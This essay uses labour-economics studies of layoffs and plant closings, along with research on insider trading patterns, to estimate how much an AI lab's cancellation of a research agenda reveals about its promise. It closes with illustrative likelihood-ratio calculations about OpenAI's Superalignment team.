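When the cause of a cut is neutral, an agenda's survival is not evidence for or against it. But when managers choose what to cut, surviving a cut that ends most agendas counts in an agenda's favor as much as being one of the few cut counts against it.

A lab can choose which team to cut on merit without judging each of the team's agendas. If leaders close the weakest of ten teams, every agenda in that team ends, good or bad, so the closure is much weaker evidence about any one agenda than about the team.

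The criterion managers used to rank agendas also matters. OpenAI's cuts to "side quests" were selective, but a ranking by usefulness to current products may have little to do with whether an agenda would reach its research goal. If the two are unrelated, the ratio is 1 no matter how few agendas the lab cuts.

### Layoffs and plant closings

Labour economists have tested the difference between selective and wholesale cuts by comparing laid-off workers with workers whose plants closed. *Layoffs and Lemons* (Gibbons and Katz, 1991) assumes that an employer knows more about its workers' abilities than other employers do. If it can choose whom to lay off, it will lay off its least able workers, and other employers will infer this and offer them less. When a whole plant closes, everyone loses their job, whatever their ability, so other employers have no reason to think badly of them. Laid-off workers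 should therefore earn less in their next jobs than workers from closed plants, but the two groups should have earned about the same before.

Gibbons and Katz checked this with American government surveys from 1984 and 1986, using 3,427 men who had lost jobs and found new ones. Among the 1,179 white-collar workers, laid-off men earned about 6% less in their new jobs than similar men whose plants had closed, even though the two groups had earned almost the same before. In a related sample of white-collar and blue-collar men, those laid off also spent about 25% longer out of work, but some may have been waiting for their old employer to call them back.

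Blue-collar workers showed no such gap in their new earnings. Union contracts covered far more of their jobs and usually required employers to lay off the newest workers first. Layoffs by seniority are selective, but they do not depend on the employer's opinion of the worker. Similarly, when a lab cuts research agendas by product relevance, its choice need not depend on whether an agenda is promising.

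The white-collar gap rose to about 8% among men who had spent at least two years in the old job, and there was no clear gap among those with less time. One explanation is that an employer needs time to find out how good a worker is. By the same reasoning, a lab that ends an agenda after six months has had less time to learn whether it was promising.

Gibbons and Katz did not regard their results as proof that employers hold private information. The same pattern could arise if every employer could see a worker's ability, but wages adjusted slowly and were corrected when a laid-off worker found a new job. This doubt matters little for the comparison with AI labs, because the laid-off workers were less able on average under both explanations.

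Later evidence is a more serious challenge. *Displacement, Asymmetric Information, and Heterogeneous Human Capital* (Hu and Taber, 2011) repeated the comparison with surveys from 1984 to 2008 and found that the prediction clearly held only for white men. White men in white-collar jobs lost about 9.3% of their earnings after a layoff and 6.5% after a plant closing. White women's losses were nearly equal, at 5.3% and 4.7%. Black men lost only 3.1% after a layoff but 11.2% after a closing, though the white-collar sample included just 280 of them, and a raw gap of that size could have arisen by chance.

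Hu and Taber kept the original theory but added that a plant closing can be bad news too, because a shock severe enough to close a plant may also have reduced demand for its workers' skills elsewhere. They also described earlier studies that explained the original gap in other ways, such as laid-off workers having come from larger firms that paid more, or people remembering layoffs and closings differently. They did not think these studies had settled the matter.

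A wholesale cut at an AI lab may also carry information about the agendas it ends. A lab that closes its whole robotics division may have concluded that robotics in general has poor prospects, although it has not compared the agendas within the division.

Layoffs also seem to be a weaker signal of low ability when many people are losing their jobs through bad luck. Suppose 4% of workers are always unemployed because of low ability. They make up four-fifths of the unemployed when unemployment is 5%, but only half when it is 8%. Nakamura (2007), in *Layoffs and Lemons over the Business Cycle*, modeled this idea and tested it on American workers who lost their jobs in the 1980s. Their later change in earnings was about two percentage points better for each extra percentage point of unemployment in their state when they lost the job.

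This supports treating the end of an agenda as weaker evidence of failure if it came during an industry-wide compute shortage than if it came when chips were plentiful. But Nakamura's estimate pools layoffs with plant closings, which should not carry the same stigma, so part of the estimated effect may come from something other than a weaker signal.

A large cut can also begin selectively. *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement* (Birinci, Park and See, 2025) uses Canadian records that give the date and reason for each worker's departure. In mass layoffs, about a quarter of the workers were laid off before the main month of job losses. These workers had earned less and seemed less productive than those laid off later, and they lost more income afterwards. If labs behave similarly, an agenda that ends in the first round of cuts to a shrinking division is more likely to be unpromising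 than one that ends when the whole division closes.

Birinci and colleagues also looked for signs that the best workers quit early, before the main cuts, and found none. Early quitters tended to earn less than those who quit later. This counts somewhat against the idea that poaching mainly removes the leaders of promising agendas. But leading AI researchers get far more outside offers than most workers, so they may well behave differently.

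### Trades that only look routine

Share sales by company insiders offer another test, because insiders sell for many reasons besides bad news. The dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model cannot tell an informed seller from one who needs cash. *Decoding Inside Information* (Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski, 2012) found that an insider's past trades help separate the two.

They studied American executives, directors and large shareholders who had traded their own company's shares in each of the three previous years. They called a trader "routine" if he or she had traded in the same calendar month for at least three years in a row, as someone who buys shares with an annual bonus might, and "opportunistic" otherwise. Between 1986 and 2007, routine traders made 55% of the trades in the sample.

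Cohen and colleagues then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the shares each group bought and betting against those it sold. With companies weighted by size, copying the opportunistic traders earned 0.82% a month more than the shares' risk would explain, while copying the routine traders lost 0.20%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With companies weighted equally, the figures were gains of 1.80% and 0.43%, and the second was only marginally significant. A regular pattern in someone's past trades was therefore enough to identify more than half of the trades as apparently uninformative.

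Biggerstaff, Cicero and Wintoki (2016) challenged this result in *Insider Trading Patterns*. They pointed out that an insider with bad news that will take months to emerge may sell a little each month until it does. In their data, which ran to 2012, shares gained about 0.7% a month more than expected during a run of sales, then lost 1.2% to 1.4% in the month after it ended. Treating each month of sales as a separate trade mixes the gains with the losses and hides the information.

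Traders who would have been routine by Cohen and colleagues' definition spread their trades over several months more often than the others. Biggerstaff and colleagues accounted for this by looking only at isolated trades and at what followed the end of a run of trades. They found that "routine" sales predicted falls about as large as opportunistic sales did. Routine purchases also predicted gains, though somewhat smaller ones.

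An insider might have begun selling for ordinary reasons and stopped on hearing bad news, which would produce a similar pattern. Biggerstaff and colleagues simulated runs of sales that began at random and stopped just before the worst month. In the simulations, shares did better than expected from the first sale until three months after the last. After the real sales they did worse, which suggests that many insiders already had bad news when they started.

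Even trades scheduled in advance can reflect private information, because insiders choose when the schedule starts and ends. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Jagolinzer (2009) on insiders who publicly committed to future sales under a legal trading plan. These insiders tended to start their plans before bad news and cancel them before good performance.

A lab's annual budget review may take place every January whatever the state of the research, but somebody still decides which agendas to put forward for cuts. So when a lab describes a closure as routine, as OpenAI did with its Mission Alignment team, an outsider should move the likelihood ratio towards 1, but not all the way.

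### A known cause does not rule out a hidden result

When a lab drops an agenda, finding a cause unrelated to the agenda's results makes unpublished negative results less likely, because that cause already explains the decision. But the lab may still have had bad results, then lost the agenda in a merger before anyone acted on them.

Suppose u and p are both 0.3, half of all agendas are promising, and the lab has results bad enough to end half of the unpromising agendas and one in twenty of the promising ones. Before any news about a given agenda, the chance that the lab holds such a result for it is 27.5%. When an outsider hears that the agenda has ended, the chance rises to 56%, because a bad result would explain the news. If she then learns that a merger would have ended the agenda whatever its results, the chance falls back to 27.5% rather than to zero, because the merger doesn't change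 the results of experiments the lab has already run.

That calculation assumes the merger affected both kinds of agenda equally. If u is 0.4 and p is 0.2, discovering the merger leaves a 35% chance of a hidden bad result, because the merger is a sign that the agenda was weaker.

An event that seems to explain why a lab dropped an agenda can be evidence for a bad result, rather than against one, if the bad result caused the event. In the earlier example of a lab that refuses compute mostly to agendas with bad results, an outsider who learns of a refusal should raise their estimate of the chance of a bad result from 27.5% to 60%. News that a team was "starved of compute" can therefore make a bad result seem either less or more likely, depending on why the lab refused.

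Explaining away also works fully only if the other cause was enough to end the agenda by itself, and a departure often isn't. If a director leaves and four of her five agendas continue, her departure is a poor explanation for the end of the fifth. OpenAI continued its work on human feedback after Dario Amodei left, so an outsider who blamed his departure for the end of another agenda would need to explain why that agenda depended on him more. Outsiders can usually find out which agendas survived the same event more easily than they can find out about a private result.

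### Two questions about Superalignment

OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team in May 2024 is evidence about whether the lab's support was ever firm enough to last, which matters to someone thinking of joining or funding a similar team. It is also evidence, for someone choosing a research topic, about whether the team's technical approaches, such as weak-to-strong generalisation and scalable oversight, were promising.

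Here, a *viable* team is one that OpenAI's leaders would normally have kept staffed and supplied with compute for its planned four years. The reported compute refusals and the loss of the team's leaders are evidence against viability, because both are much more likely in a team without firm support. Suppose such events end 50% to 70% of non-viable teams in their first year. They might also end 10% to 20% of viable ones, since a boardroom fight like the one in November 2023 could damage even a well-supported team. If bad results end 5% of the remaining teams of either kind, a non-viable team is between 2.2 and 4.9 times as likely as a viable one to end in its first year.

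The same events are much closer to neutral as evidence about the technical approaches. As an extreme case, suppose they would have ended 60% of such agendas within a year, whether or not the agendas were promising. The team lasted less than a year and was reportedly short of compute, so it had little chance to discover that an approach didn't work. If bad results end 15% of the remaining unpromising agendas and 5% of the remaining promising ones, an unpromising agenda is about 1.1 times as likely to be dropped as a promising one.

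At the other extreme, OpenAI's leaders may have refused compute partly because early results disappointed them. Suppose the refusals and departures then end 70% of unpromising agendas and 50% of promising ones, and bad results end 30% of the remaining unpromising agendas and 5% of the remaining promising ones. An unpromising agenda is still only 1.5 times as likely to end as a promising one.

| Question and assumption | Other causes end it (if bad / if good) | Results end the rest (if bad / if good) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "bad", from 50% |
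|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the team viable? Lower estimate | 50% / 20% | 5% / 5% | 2.2 | 69% |
| Was the team viable? Higher estimate | 70% / 10% | 5% / 5% | 4.9 | 83% |
| Were its approaches promising? Neutral causes | 60% / 60% | 15% / 5% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Were its approaches promising? Compute partly followed results | 70% / 50% | 30% / 5% | 1.5 | 60% |

"Bad" means non-viable in the first two rows and unpromising in the last two. All the rates are guesses, but the ratios for the approaches would stay low under many other guesses. If other causes would have ended at least half of promising agendas, the ratio cannot exceed 2, however good the lab is at spotting failure.

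These figures leave out Jan Leike's decision to continue with the same methods at Anthropic. If departing leaders restart 60% of promising agendas and 30% of unpromising ones, his decision halves the ratio. If they are so attached to their ideas that they restart 50% of unpromising ones, it lowers the ratio by only a sixth. Across both assumptions, the ratio for the approaches ranges from roughly 0.5 to 1.3, which puts the probability that they were unpromising between 35% and 56%. Multiplying the ratios this way assumes that, for equally promising approaches, OpenAI's reason for closing the team did not affect Leike's decision to carry on.

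The most useful missing fact is why OpenAI refused the compute. If a document showed that leaders refused because of the early results, the estimated share of promising agendas ended by other causes might fall from 50% to 20%. With the other rates from the last row, the ratio would rise to 3.3 before allowing for Leike's move. Early results are a less likely reason if, as one of Kahn's sources said, the refusals had gone on from the start.
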